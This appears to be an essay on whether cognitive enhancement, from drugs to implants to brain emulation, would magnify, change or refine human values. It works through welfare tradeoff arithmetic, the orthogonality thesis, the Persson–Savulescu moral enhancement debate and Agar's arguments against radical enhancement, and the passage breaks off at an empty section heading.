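# Human Values and Self-Interest Under Cognitive Enhancement

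## What enhancement is and what it means for values to stay the same

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's ability to think, learn, remember or decide. Coffee does this a little and schooling a good deal more. Drugs, brain implants, genetic selection and artificial intelligence might do it on a scale nobody has seen. Much of the debate concerns safety, fairness and cost. A separate question is what more capable people would want. Someone who becomes much cleverer might pursue the same aims with more power or might come to care about different things, and the difference matters a lot, especially to other people.

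People who have thought about how cognitive enhancement would affect values tend to give one of three answers. Some think it magnifies the motives people already have, selfish and generous alike. Others think it changes those motives, perhaps in ways the person would have refused beforehand. The most hopeful answer is that clearer thinking brings people closer to the values they would endorse on reflection. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because "enhancement", "selfish" and "the same values" can each mean several different things.

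### Routes and degrees

*Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". Because it includes external systems, this definition covers e-mail, the web and even peer-reviewed journals, as well as pills. Writers on the ethics of enhancement mostly use the word more narrowly, for biomedical interventions that go beyond what health requires. On that usage, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) points out, no technology is an enhancement in itself. For example, ankle surgery is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage.

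Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, also distinguish enhancements from mere tools. A calculator gets someone to the right answer without making them better at arithmetic, so Erler and Müller put it in the wider category of "intellectual augmentation". For questions about values, the wider definition is more useful, since what a person can do to the world depends on their tools as much as on their memory. The distinction still matters in one respect, because a drug or an electrode, unlike a calculator, acts on the organ that produces a person's motives.

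The main routes differ in how they work:

- External tools run from notebooks to AI advisers that help doctors reach a diagnosis.
- Drugs include modafinil and Ritalin, which some students take before exams.
- Brain stimulation changes neural activity with electric current, in its milder forms from outside the skull.
- Implants place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a computer, which reads the brain's signals and in some designs sends signals back.
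- Genetic selection means choosing, among possible embryos, those whose DNA predicts higher ability.
- Whole brain emulation, still hypothetical, means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer.

Genetic selection differs from other kinds of enhancement because it produces a different person. There is no earlier self whose values could stay the same, so the comparison has to be between parents and children.

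When Bostrom and Roache surveyed the field, biomedical methods typically improved scores on a laboratory test by 10 to 20%, while memory tricks could improve performance on a narrow memorisation task by 1,000% or more. But the drugs had broader effects. Unlike a trick for memorising digits, a small gain in working memory helps with nearly everything.

Some philosophers care more about how far an enhancement goes than how it works. Nicholas Agar, quoted in Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), calls an enhancement moderate if it takes an ability to a level within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and radical if it greatly exceeds that level. His benchmarks are people like Albert Einstein and the sprinter Usain Bolt. A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that computers have already given people intellectual powers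 far beyond what was possible in the eighteenth century, so whether an enhancement counts as radical depends on when it is judged. It also depends on the person's starting ability. Proposals for human intelligence amplification, meaning large increases of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, would take an average person to the upper part of the existing human range and someone already there well past it.

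Posthumans go a step beyond radical enhancement. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could reach without new technology. The paper lists healthspan, cognition and emotion as the three such capacities, so a person of ordinary intelligence who stayed fit and active to the age of 300 would qualify. Emotion here means the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people, and a large change in how someone responds to other people is already close to a change in what they care about.

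### Motives, behaviour and final values

Self-interest is the motive of concern for one's own welfare, power and survival. Selfish behaviour is conduct that favours the person acting at other people's expense, and it can come from several motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* likewise defines altruism by motive, as the desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. It notes that people sometimes use the word more loosely, judging only by results, as when they call a mother bear altruistic for defending her cubs. In ordinary speech, "selfish" is also a moral criticism. Chicago Booth Review's *Selfishness* attributes to Adam Smith the view that "self-interested" describes a motive while "selfish" condemns an act.

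Behaviour does not always reveal motive. *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* compares two people who each help someone. One wants to make her spouse happy, while the other helps only as a means to her own ends. Nobody could tell them apart on a given evening, but if helping stopped serving the second person's ends, only the first would keep helping. A person who cares about others may also act selfishly because the situation makes generosity impossible or ruinous.

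If doing what you most want to do made you selfish, as some people argue, everyone would be selfish and the word would be useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing egoism, contrasts a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes a comrade onto it. Both do what they most desire, but only the second is selfish.

A final value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they want because it helps them get something else. Money is the standard example of an instrumental value. Bostrom points out that health and money are good to have but not good in themselves, and that they do harm in unlucky cases, as when someone is robbed and murdered for their money. It can be hard to tell which kind of value motivates an act. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, imagines Pam, who saves Jim from a burning building.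 Most people would say that she wanted Jim to live. A psychological egoist, who thinks all motives are ultimately self-interested, says that Jim's survival was a means to something Pam wanted for herself.

Any serious enhancement will change instrumental values, but this isn't worrying, because people can change what they want as a means without starting to care about anything new. For example, a person who acquires a perfect memory stops wanting notebooks, and a donor who gets better at reading evidence may switch charities.

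### Three senses of "stable values"

Bostrom describes a person in the early stages of becoming posthuman. She used to watch four hours of television a day and spend weekends in the pub talking about football. Now she plays the saxophone in a jazz band and works on a novel, and she and her new friends set up a local branch of a charity for political prisoners. The example raises the question of whether her values have stayed the same.

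If values stay the same only when behaviour does, then an enhanced person's values have plainly changed. This definition is the easiest to check and the least interesting, since by that standard learning to drive would also change a person's values.

If stable values mean the same final values, the story doesn't settle whether hers were stable. She may always have wanted enjoyment, good company and a more just world, and television was the best she could manage after work. Or her concern for the prisoners may be entirely new. Much real behaviour would be just as ambiguous.

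In a more permissive sense, values count as stable if they change only in ways the earlier person would endorse. Blackford argues that people's present values already include some openness to change. Children want to grow up, and medical students want to become doctors, knowing roughly that their priorities will change. Value drift is change in final values that the earlier person or society did not choose and would not endorse.

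Agar uses the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* to explain why the earlier person should judge an enhancement, even though the later one knows more. In the Notre Dame review's retelling, aliens take over sleeping humans, who wake with their own memories but the aliens' values. The converts are delighted and start recruiting their neighbours. Their approval is no evidence that the change was good, because the process that changed their values also produced the approval. Philosophers call a decision a transformative choice if its outcome changes the values the chooser will later use to judge it.

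But the earlier person is not an ideal judge either. Blackford remarks that if past generations had foreseen how attitudes to sex and war would change, they might well have prevented changes that now look like progress. So a great deal depends on whether "would endorse" means endorse immediately or only after much more learning and thought.

### A weight on other people's gains

A small piece of arithmetic makes the difference between motives and behaviour easier to see. Suppose a person picks whichever option has the highest score, where

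score = own gain + *a* × others' gain.

The number *a* is the weight the person puts on other people. At 0 they ignore others, and at 1 they count others' gains as equal to their own. Below 0 they will accept a loss themselves to see others worse off. Psychologists call this number a welfare tradeoff ratio, and *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) uses exactly this formula. The score represents the person's preferences, not how well their life goes. Economists use "utility" for both, a confusion that *Lessons from economics* warns about.

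Let *a*, the weight a person gives to others' gains and losses, be 0.25. The person can keep 4 units and give others nothing, which scores 4, or share, ending up with 3 while others get 2, which scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. They therefore keep the 4 units. Now suppose an enhancement enables them to create an invention that would bring them 4 and everyone else 40. This scores 4 + 10 = 14, so the person becomes a benefactor. If the enhancement also enables a fraud that would bring them 20 and take 20 from others, the fraud scores 20 − 5 = 15, so the person commits it. Observers who met this person at different stages would describe three different characters, even though *a* stayed at 0.25.

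Is 0.25 a realistic figure? Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss university students make a long series of choices about dividing money. When they were better off than the other person, the students would on average give up 33 cents to raise the other's payoff by a dollar, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.33. About half of them were moderate altruists, who would give up 15 cents. Another 40% or so were strong altruists, who would give up 86. Plugging those weights into the example gives these scores:

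| Option (own gain, others' gain) | *a* = 0.15, moderate altruists | *a* = 0.25, the example | *a* = 0.33, average student | *a* = 0.86, strong altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share (3, 2) | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Invention (4, 40) | 10 | 14 | 17.2 | 38.4 |
| Fraud (20, −20) | 17 | 15 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

Before the enhancement, everyone with a weight below 0.5 keeps the 4 units, so people at 0.15 and 0.33 act the same way. Afterwards, the fraud beats the invention for anyone below about 0.27, so the person at 0.15 chooses the fraud and the person at 0.33 chooses the invention. The payoffs are made up, and a single weight cannot express the view, held by many people, that taking from others is worse than failing to give. But even with different numbers, differences in motive too small to notice in ordinary life can matter a great deal once the options are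 large.

### Telling new motives from new options

Behaviour after an enhancement therefore reveals a change of motive only if the options stay fixed. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the enhancement had cut *a* from 0.25 to 0.05 and made the invention possible but not the fraud, the person would still have chosen the invention, by 6 to 4, and would have seemed kinder despite caring less about others.

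Experiments with real money show the same pattern. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Many people refuse unequal offers. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, work through the case of players who would refuse anything under 40%. When two such players compete for a single offer of 3%, each will accept if they expect the other to, because refusing can no longer prevent the unfair result. In experiments, too, refusals drop sharply when responders compete, which can happen without anyone becoming greedier.

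The example also shows that beliefs matter as well as options, because the gains in the formula are the ones the person expects. If a cleverer person works out that sharing would bring others 8 units and not 2, sharing scores 5 and beats keeping, although an outsider would say that the choices on offer had not changed. Changes in belief are especially hard to control for here because cognitive enhancement works largely by changing what people understand.

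A single weight is also too simple. Bruhin and colleagues found that their strong altruists would pay 86 cents to give someone a dollar when ahead of that person and only 19 cents when behind. An enhancement that moved one of them from behind to ahead would make them look far more generous without changing their preferences. About a tenth of the students disliked being behind so much that they would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone ahead of them. A person like that would turn down the invention, since it leaves everyone else with ten times as much. Qi and colleagues note that the weight also falls with social distance. If enhanced people came to feel remote from everyone else, they might give less while following the same rule as before.

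A single either-or choice shows only whether the weight lies above or below some threshold. Someone who refuses to lend another person a coat might care about them almost as much as about themselves, or might wish them harm. Qi and colleagues calculate that locating a weight to within 0.1, anywhere between −2 and 3, would take 49 such choices. Their alternative is a slider on which position *x* gives the person a fixed sum minus *cx*² and the partner a fixed sum plus 2*cx*, where *c* sets the scale. The score peaks where *x* equals *a*, so one response gives the weight. The natural test of an enhancement would be to offer the same slider, with the same partner and payoffs, before and after.

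The three answers about enhancement and values lead to different predictions about *a*. If enhancement magnifies existing motives, *a* stays fixed and only the options grow, so someone who measured 0.25 before should measure about 0.25 after, however they have used their new powers. If it changes what people want, as Agar assumes in arguing against radical enhancement, *a* could shift either way. If it brings people closer to their considered values, which is roughly the hope behind Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman, *a* moves toward the weight the person would endorse. Testing that last prediction requires asking people before enhancement what weight they would like to have. If someone at 0.25 says she would rather be at 0.5, a later reading of 0.5 supports the hopeful view and a reading of 0.1 counts against it, though both are changes. However, the hopeful view is about the answer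 she would reach after long reflection, which may differ from her offhand one.

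## The view that enhancement magnifies the motives people already have

The simplest prediction is that people who become more capable will go on wanting the same things and get more of them. Learning chemistry enables someone to make both medicines and poisons, but doesn't determine which they make. On this view, greater intelligence has the same effect in every domain, so people become better at pursuing whatever selfish or generous aims they already have.

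People's choices about which traits to enhance might help keep their motives the same. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Ethics of Using Brain Implants to Upgrade Yourself*, the researcher Anders Sandberg describes a study that asked students which mental traits they would be willing to enhance. They were happy to improve their attention, alertness and rote memory, but only 9% would enhance their kindness. If buyers behave like those students, the market will mostly supply enhancements that improve ability, with very few that make people kinder.

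The computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes the resulting worry in a slide titled *Should Humans Become Super-intelligent Machines?* He expects people to want to move their minds into machines so they can live indefinitely and gain superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. "But humans have selfish values: dangerous", he writes. Hibbard adds that the highest IQ is only twice the average, while the largest computers are 100,000 times the average, so he thinks the move would end a long trend toward social equality. The IQ comparison is loose, because IQ scores rank people rather than measure mental power in units. Still, a selfish person running on the world's largest computer might not need the cooperation of the many ordinary people a selfish genius depends on today.

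Dan Faggella, a writer on AI and transhumanism, titled one of his essays "Cognitive Enhancement Will Yield Conflict". In an interview by Faggella (2015), *The 5 Ps that Will Drive Transhumanism*, the security scholar Nayef Al-Rodhan calls man "an emotional, amoral, egoist". Al-Rodhan thinks people's moral compass follows their perceived self-interest and shifts with their circumstances. This complicates Hibbard's warning, because enhancement might change what people see as their interest without changing their egoism. Enhanced egoists would then cooperate more if they saw that it benefited them, or less if they no longer needed anybody.

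### The orthogonality thesis

These warnings assume that great intelligence does not automatically bring good motives, and Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it need not. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and those skills are as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing a disease. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long.

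Some of the support comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a person could learn every fact about other people's suffering and remain indifferent to it. But the thesis could still be true if he was wrong. Even if some moral beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have stronger desires that override them.

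Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and perhaps it is. But the man could still be extremely good at scheduling painful events, such as dental appointments, for Tuesdays, and that skill would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

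The orthogonality thesis is about which artificial minds are possible, so it does not imply that a particular mind will keep its goals as it becomes more intelligent. Similarly, a person of almost any height can have almost any weight, within limits, but children still get heavier as they grow taller. Someone could accept Bostrom's thesis and still expect every enhanced human to become kinder, or crueller.

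Humans also make up what Bostrom calls a small and fairly tight cluster among possible minds. He remarks that an observer who saw the brains of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, side by side might not be able to tell which was whose. So it would be rash to assume that humans can combine any goal with any ability. But the magnification view does not depend on the stranger combinations. Hibbard's worry is reasonable as long as selfish people can be very clever, which few would deny.

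### From partial concern to catastrophe

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future*. They use it to argue for moral enhancement, an intervention meant to improve people's motives or moral judgement rather than their abilities.

For nearly all of their history, humans lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, with technology that affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, suggest that human moral psychology is still adapted to those conditions. According to the *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), people care most about the near future, themselves and a few individuals close to them, and cannot respond adequately to the suffering of large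 groups. Their reluctance to harm is stronger than their willingness to help, but it too is mostly limited to a small circle.

The next step in the argument is that harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car in a city could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone will get the chance to save as many. Growing knowledge also gives more people the power to do harm. Around the middle of the twentieth century, a few states acquired weapons that could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century, using biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to cause harm on that scale, a population of billions is bound to include some who do.

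They conclude that until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement, scientific progress makes things worse in one respect, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger by speeding up that progress. They think everyone should have to use moral enhancement if it ever becomes safe.

The risk of a catastrophe depends on how many people have the means to cause one. Suppose *n* people do, and each has an independent chance *p* of causing one over some period. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

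| People with the means (*n*) | *p* = 1 in a million | *p* = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 63% |

Nobody in this table becomes worse as *n* grows. Making everyone ten times less likely to use the weapon helps a great deal, but a tenfold increase in the number who have it cancels the improvement. That is why Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement to reach everybody. Better defences could also reduce the risk. Under the formula, a defence that stops nine attempts in ten does as much good as making everyone ten times less likely to try.

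The 2008 argument concentrates on malicious people, but the later version depends less on them. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) grant William MacAskill's point that people rarely do harm for its own sake, but they still expect people to do a lot of harm as a means to, or a side effect of, smaller benefits for themselves and those near to them. The imaginary fraudster with an *a* of 0.25, who cared somewhat about other people, is an example. This version of the argument is more plausible because ordinary partiality is much more common than a desire to end the world, though the harms it predicts may be less extreme.

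### Whether harming is easier than helping

The bioethicist John Harris has been the argument's most persistent critic. In much of *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Harris disputes the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. Persson and Savulescu had cited the Virginia Tech shootings of 2007, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save that many in the same time. Harris answers with a passenger on a flight to Detroit in 2009 who overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb and probably saved all 290 people aboard. He also points to vaccines. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people before a World Health Organization campaign eradicated it.

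Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues are possible only when something already threatens many people and someone is in a position to stop it. The campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, whereas someone who released the virus in the world's major airports could start an epidemic far more quickly. Persson and Savulescu also argue that a life depends on countless conditions and ends if any one of them is removed. No rescuer can secure all of these conditions, so a rescuer deserves credit for only part of the good life that follows.

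This last argument is weak. By Persson and Savulescu's own definition, benefiting someone means making them better off than they would have been without the action. Someone who saves a woman from drowning, after which she lives happily for another forty years, has therefore given her forty years, as many as a murderer would have taken. The point about opportunities is better, and so is a further point about permanence. A single act could end worthwhile life on Earth forever, which Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, but no single act could guarantee that worthwhile life continues. This narrower claim is enough for their argument, which is about catastrophes.

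Harris also complains that Persson and Savulescu worry too much about wickedness and not enough about stupidity. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots and that one might be too many. Cognitive enhancement ought to reduce that danger. Persson and Savulescu answer that they called moral enhancement necessary but not sufficient. In their 2024 paper, they say that cognitive enhancement may be necessary too, so that people can better predict the consequences of their actions.

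### The cost of holding back

If making people cleverer is dangerous until they are also morally better, it seems that cognitive enhancement should wait. Harris objects that people die every day of things that faster science might prevent, so waiting would lead to more deaths. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that making people more altruistic with drugs or genetic changes would itself take great scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement is likely to help bring about. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also extend Harris's objection, arguing that putting moral enhancement first would delay moral enhancement along with everything else.

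Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replies that the gain looks small only to people who already live well. For someone facing disease or crop failure, it could be very large. And if humanity needs brighter scientists and politicians to deal with climate change, refusing to enhance them also risks its survival.

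Persson and Savulescu protest that they never proposed a halt. They had said that progress was worse "in one respect", not all things considered, and they ask why science can't advance on both fronts, with some of the extra research going toward moral enhancement. This position is reasonable but milder than some of their own statements. Fenton quotes their 2008 claim that it "will be bad for us" if scientific knowledge keeps growing, even by traditional means. Persson and Savulescu have since speculated that technology became worse on balance once it could cause Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle it responsibly.

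The remaining disagreement is mostly about speed. Harris and Fenton expect cleverer people to produce vaccines and other defences fast enough to keep up with new weapons, and Persson and Savulescu doubt it. Neither side offers an estimate. Both could be right about different technologies, since a smallpox vaccine offers no protection against a nuclear bomb.

### Better reasoning as moral improvement

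Harris also objects that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, which bears directly on whether motives and abilities are separate. He argues that racism, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs about other groups and reckless generalisation from particular cases, which education and clearer thinking can correct. Harris credits education, public disapproval, growing knowledge and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the past century, and sees no need for biological measures.

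Persson and Savulescu agree that learning the truth helps but deny that it is enough. People often know what is right and fail to do it, as Harris himself admits. Cognitive enhancement would not obviously help someone who lacks motivation rather than knowledge. Persson and Savulescu suspect that anti-racism is quite often a façade over a xenophobia that flares up when resources run short, and give Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as examples.

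Distinguishing beliefs from final values resolves part of this dispute. If an employer turns away foreigners because he wrongly thinks they are dishonest, better reasoning may change whom he hires without changing his final values. This is consistent with the magnification view. But if better reasoning led him to care about foreigners whose welfare had meant nothing to him before, that would count against the view.

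The historical evidence is not conclusive either. Persson and Savulescu suggest that moral improvement since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technological progress. But they also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's calculation that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had been as deadly, in proportion to population, as those of a typical tribal society. That twentyfold difference is large, but it could reflect either better motives or the effect of police forces, trade and the fear of retaliation on much the same motives as before.

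Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) raises the more ambitious objection that nobody can aim at cognitive enhancement without also aiming at moral goods, because certain moral goods are essential to "cognitive flourishing". This may be true of flourishing, since an honest and fair-minded inquirer is in some sense a better thinker than a brilliant liar. But a drug that doubled a swindler's memory would be a cognitive enhancement on the ordinary definition, whether or not it helped him flourish, and his victims would have good reason to worry about it. Bostrom deals with a similar problem by writing about intelligence rather than "rationality", which some philosophers define to include sensible aims.

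### Freedom and the proposed remedy

Harris's best-known objection is to the remedy more than the danger. He quotes the God of *Paradise Lost*, who says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that people who could not choose badly would deserve no credit for choosing well.

Persson and Savulescu respond with a dilemma. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, then moral enhancement would just cause them to do what they think right more often. The best people already do this, and they are no less free than everyone else. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then the treatment could never be fully effective, because freedom would limit what it could do. The second half of the reply overlooks the possibility that a powerful enough drug would reduce how much is left undetermined, which is what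 Harris fears.

In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas argues that Milton's phrase "sufficient to have stood" is plainly false if it means that people already behave well enough. If it means only that they have the capacity to behave well, they might still want help using it.

One remedy doesn't involve changing motives at all. Persson and Savulescu have imagined a "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and prevent any decision to commit an atrocity. They argue in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restriction. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that someone who is unable to act on an immoral motive may still have it, so blocking the act might not count as moral enhancement. Leaving motives alone is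 part of the appeal for anyone who thinks they are hard to change. In the earlier table of options, the moderate altruist at 0.15 preferred fraud to invention. If a machine ruled out the fraud, the same person would become an inventor without any change in motives.

Somebody would have to design the machine or the drug programme, though. The Uehiro Centre's blog post *Moral enhancement wont work* (2014) argues that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, then so are the people who would write the policies for moral enhancement. Enhancing everyone before there are any policies would be reckless. The objection is strongest against a compulsory worldwide scheme and weaker against a person voluntarily taking a drug to be more patient with her children.

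### What has to stay the same

Taken strictly, the magnification view implies that every enhanced person keeps the same final values, which is a lot to assume. Persson and Savulescu's argument needs a weaker assumption. Even if people became kinder as they became cleverer, the danger would still grow if the number of people able to cause a catastrophe rose faster than their willingness to do so fell. An effective reply would therefore have to show that intelligence makes people much less selfish, including the most dangerous people, and not just a little less selfish on average.

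Hibbard's warning depends more heavily on motives staying stable, because it concerns what people would do after their minds move into machines. Bostrom thinks a whole brain emulation might inherit the original person's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence, but he warns that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Hibbard must also assume that people who could edit their own motives would leave the selfish ones in place.

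Persson and Savulescu's case that moral enhancement is possible creates a difficulty for them. They argue that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, citing similarities between identical twins and the claim that women on average have more empathy than men. They also give the example of hormonal castration, which already alters motivation by reducing the sex drive of paedophiles and so the risk that they will offend. But if treatments can change motives, one meant to improve memory or attention might do so unintentionally. Writers on moral enhancement have also discussed Ritalin, a study drug, as a possible way to make people more altruistic or fair.

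A well-designed drug might avoid this problem, but only tests of that drug could show that it does. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't address what happens when someone alters a brain that produces both abilities and motives. For embryo selection, the view implies that children selected for intelligence will be about as selfish as other children. The view is more plausible for external tools. An AI adviser makes its user more capable without putting anything into the brain, so if the user's motives change, the likely causes are the habit of relying on the tool and the experience of having more power, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

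## The view that enhancement changes what people want

People who think enhancement would change values expect enhanced people to lose interest in things that matter much more than a game, just as children lose interest in noughts and crosses. Children enjoy the game for its own sake until they work out that either player can always force a draw. After that, most of them never want to play again, because they have become too good at it and not because anyone talked them out of it.

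The argument starts from the claim that final values depend on a person's abilities, needs and company. An activity is rewarding only to someone with roughly the right abilities for it. Other values come from needs, and a being that never ate or aged would have little reason to care about family dinners or to plan its life in stages. A friendship depends on two people understanding each other. So an intervention that changed these things enough could change what someone cares about, even if it didn't act on the parts of the brain that produce motives. If this is right, the view doesn't depend on the clinical cases in which brain treatments have altered patients' personalities.

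Blackford criticizes this view but accepts its starting point, that typical human capacities and evolved emotions limit the values a society can have. He thinks these limits leave a lot of room for variation, and he disagrees with the view's supporters about what follows from them.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar has made the fullest case for this view, in two books. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends "species-relativism", the claim that members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the reasoning in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). According to this argument, people should pursue what promotes or honours their values. Radical enhancement may produce beings who are not human and whose experiences may lack value by human standards, so people should not pursue radical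 enhancement.

The conclusion looks too strong because the premises are only about what may happen. Agar supports it with the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that even a small chance of a terrible outcome is reason enough to hold back until someone shows it won't happen. Danaher replies that the principle is a template, so Agar still has to say how bad the outcome must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what people should do about it.

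Species membership does little to support the argument either. Agar uses the biologists' definition of a species as a population whose members can interbreed, and he expects radically enhanced people to stop having children with everyone else. Blackford thinks this barrier would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no higher than existing barriers between cultures and classes. He adds that Agar's real worries don't depend on species membership, since someone could lose all interest in her old friends and still belong to *Homo sapiens*.

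Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) contains a better version of this view. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, explains that Agar contrasts two ways of valuing an enhancement. On the "objective ideal", an enhancement is worth more the more it increases a capacity. On the "anthropocentric ideal", which Agar prefers, its worth is judged by human standards, so a smaller increase can be worth more than a larger one. Agar also separates the external goods an activity yields, such as prizes or cures, from the internal goods of exercising the capacity. External goods keep growing as ability grows, while internal goods rise up to a point and then fall.

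Agar uses chess as one example. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that power on a chip in her brain would win many games, but Agar thinks she would miss out on what Kasparov got from developing his talent over many years.

Agar explains the decline with simulation theory, according to which people understand others by simulating their mental processes. Anyone who has kicked a ball has some idea of what it is like to be the footballer Lionel Messi, but nobody knows what it would be like to be a robotic super-Messi, so nobody can value his experiences in the same way. This explains well why ordinary people would find enhanced football dull. It is less convincing about the enhanced players, who would know what their own game was like and could simulate each other. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes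 a similar point about science, that people brilliant enough to be bored by today's hardest problems could presumably find harder ones.

Relationships are harder to replace than hobbies. Agar (2014) says in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that people care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what it tells them about human beings, and that they care about the distinctively human ways in which they relate to those closest to them. Agar and McDonald (2017) argue in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* that the threat to relationships gives almost everyone a compelling reason to refuse too much enhancement. In the Bible, Job loses his seven sons and three daughters in a test of his faith. Afterwards God gives him twice the livestock he had before, along with seven more sons and three more daughters, who are the most beautiful women in the land. Even with these gains,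 hardly any parent would agree to the exchange beforehand, because parents love their particular children, not just having children. Similarly, the promise of wittier and more loyal friends after enhancement is little comfort to someone who loves the friends she has.

Unlike Job's children, who die, an enhanced person's friends would still be around, and some might choose enhancement too. The argument is strongest for someone who would have to be enhanced alone, and weaker for a couple who could do it together.

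Agar also qualifies his conclusion, telling Danaher that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman or being a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it unwise for him to become either. He thinks children born posthuman would lose nothing, but that their parents could reasonably prefer not to have children who saw them as "contemptibly primitive".

The Notre Dame review raises perhaps the most awkward objection for him. It suggests that Romans feared the all-loving Christians would welcome barbarians into the Empire, and that segregationists in the American South expected racial integration to bring chaos. Even if both groups were right that these changes threatened their fundamental values, it doesn't follow that anyone should have protected those values.

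### Whether the same person survives

Aristotle noticed a problem with wishing that a friend would become a god. If the friend would no longer be the same person, the wish is to replace him with someone better. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, applies this to people who want to become posthuman. If the change would end their existence, self-interest gives them no reason to want it. Their right to do as they like with their own bodies wouldn't cover it either, because the change would create a new person who never consented, as when parents genetically engineer an embryo.

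Walker doubts that the change would have to end anyone's existence. He imagines a man with a flesh-eating disease whose doctors replace his body piece by piece, neurons included, with artificial parts that work exactly as the old ones did. He would no longer be a *Homo sapiens*, yet everyone who knew him would say he was the same man. People may also be misled because they picture the change happening quickly. If someone grew wiser so slowly that nobody noticed from one day to the next, becoming posthuman would look much like growing up. Perhaps even a sudden change wouldn't end a person's existence. Walker imagines an island people whose babies turn into talking adults overnight, and points out that caterpillars go through a comparable change.

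These examples make it plausible that a person could survive radical enhancement, but not that her values would. Agar responds to gradualism by pointing out that dementia is also gradual. Slow dementia is less frightening than sudden dementia, but people have just as much reason to avoid it. In a separate argument about identity, Agar claims that enhanced people would find their early memories too trivial to hold on to. The Notre Dame review fairly calls this kind of argument speculative psychology, since an enhancement might just as easily strengthen memory.

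Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, tries to reach radical enhancement using only the moderate steps that Agar accepts. One generation raises its abilities a little, the new level becomes normal, and a later generation does the same again. Eventually people would have abilities that look radical by today's standards. A child born late in the sequence would need many of the steps at once, so Brennan requires that some of them take place before birth or in early childhood, and he measures each person's starting point from about the age of two. This avoids enhancing a person so much that she feels cut off from her own past. But values would still change between generations, and the first generation might be appalled by the last.

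### Why expected value breaks down

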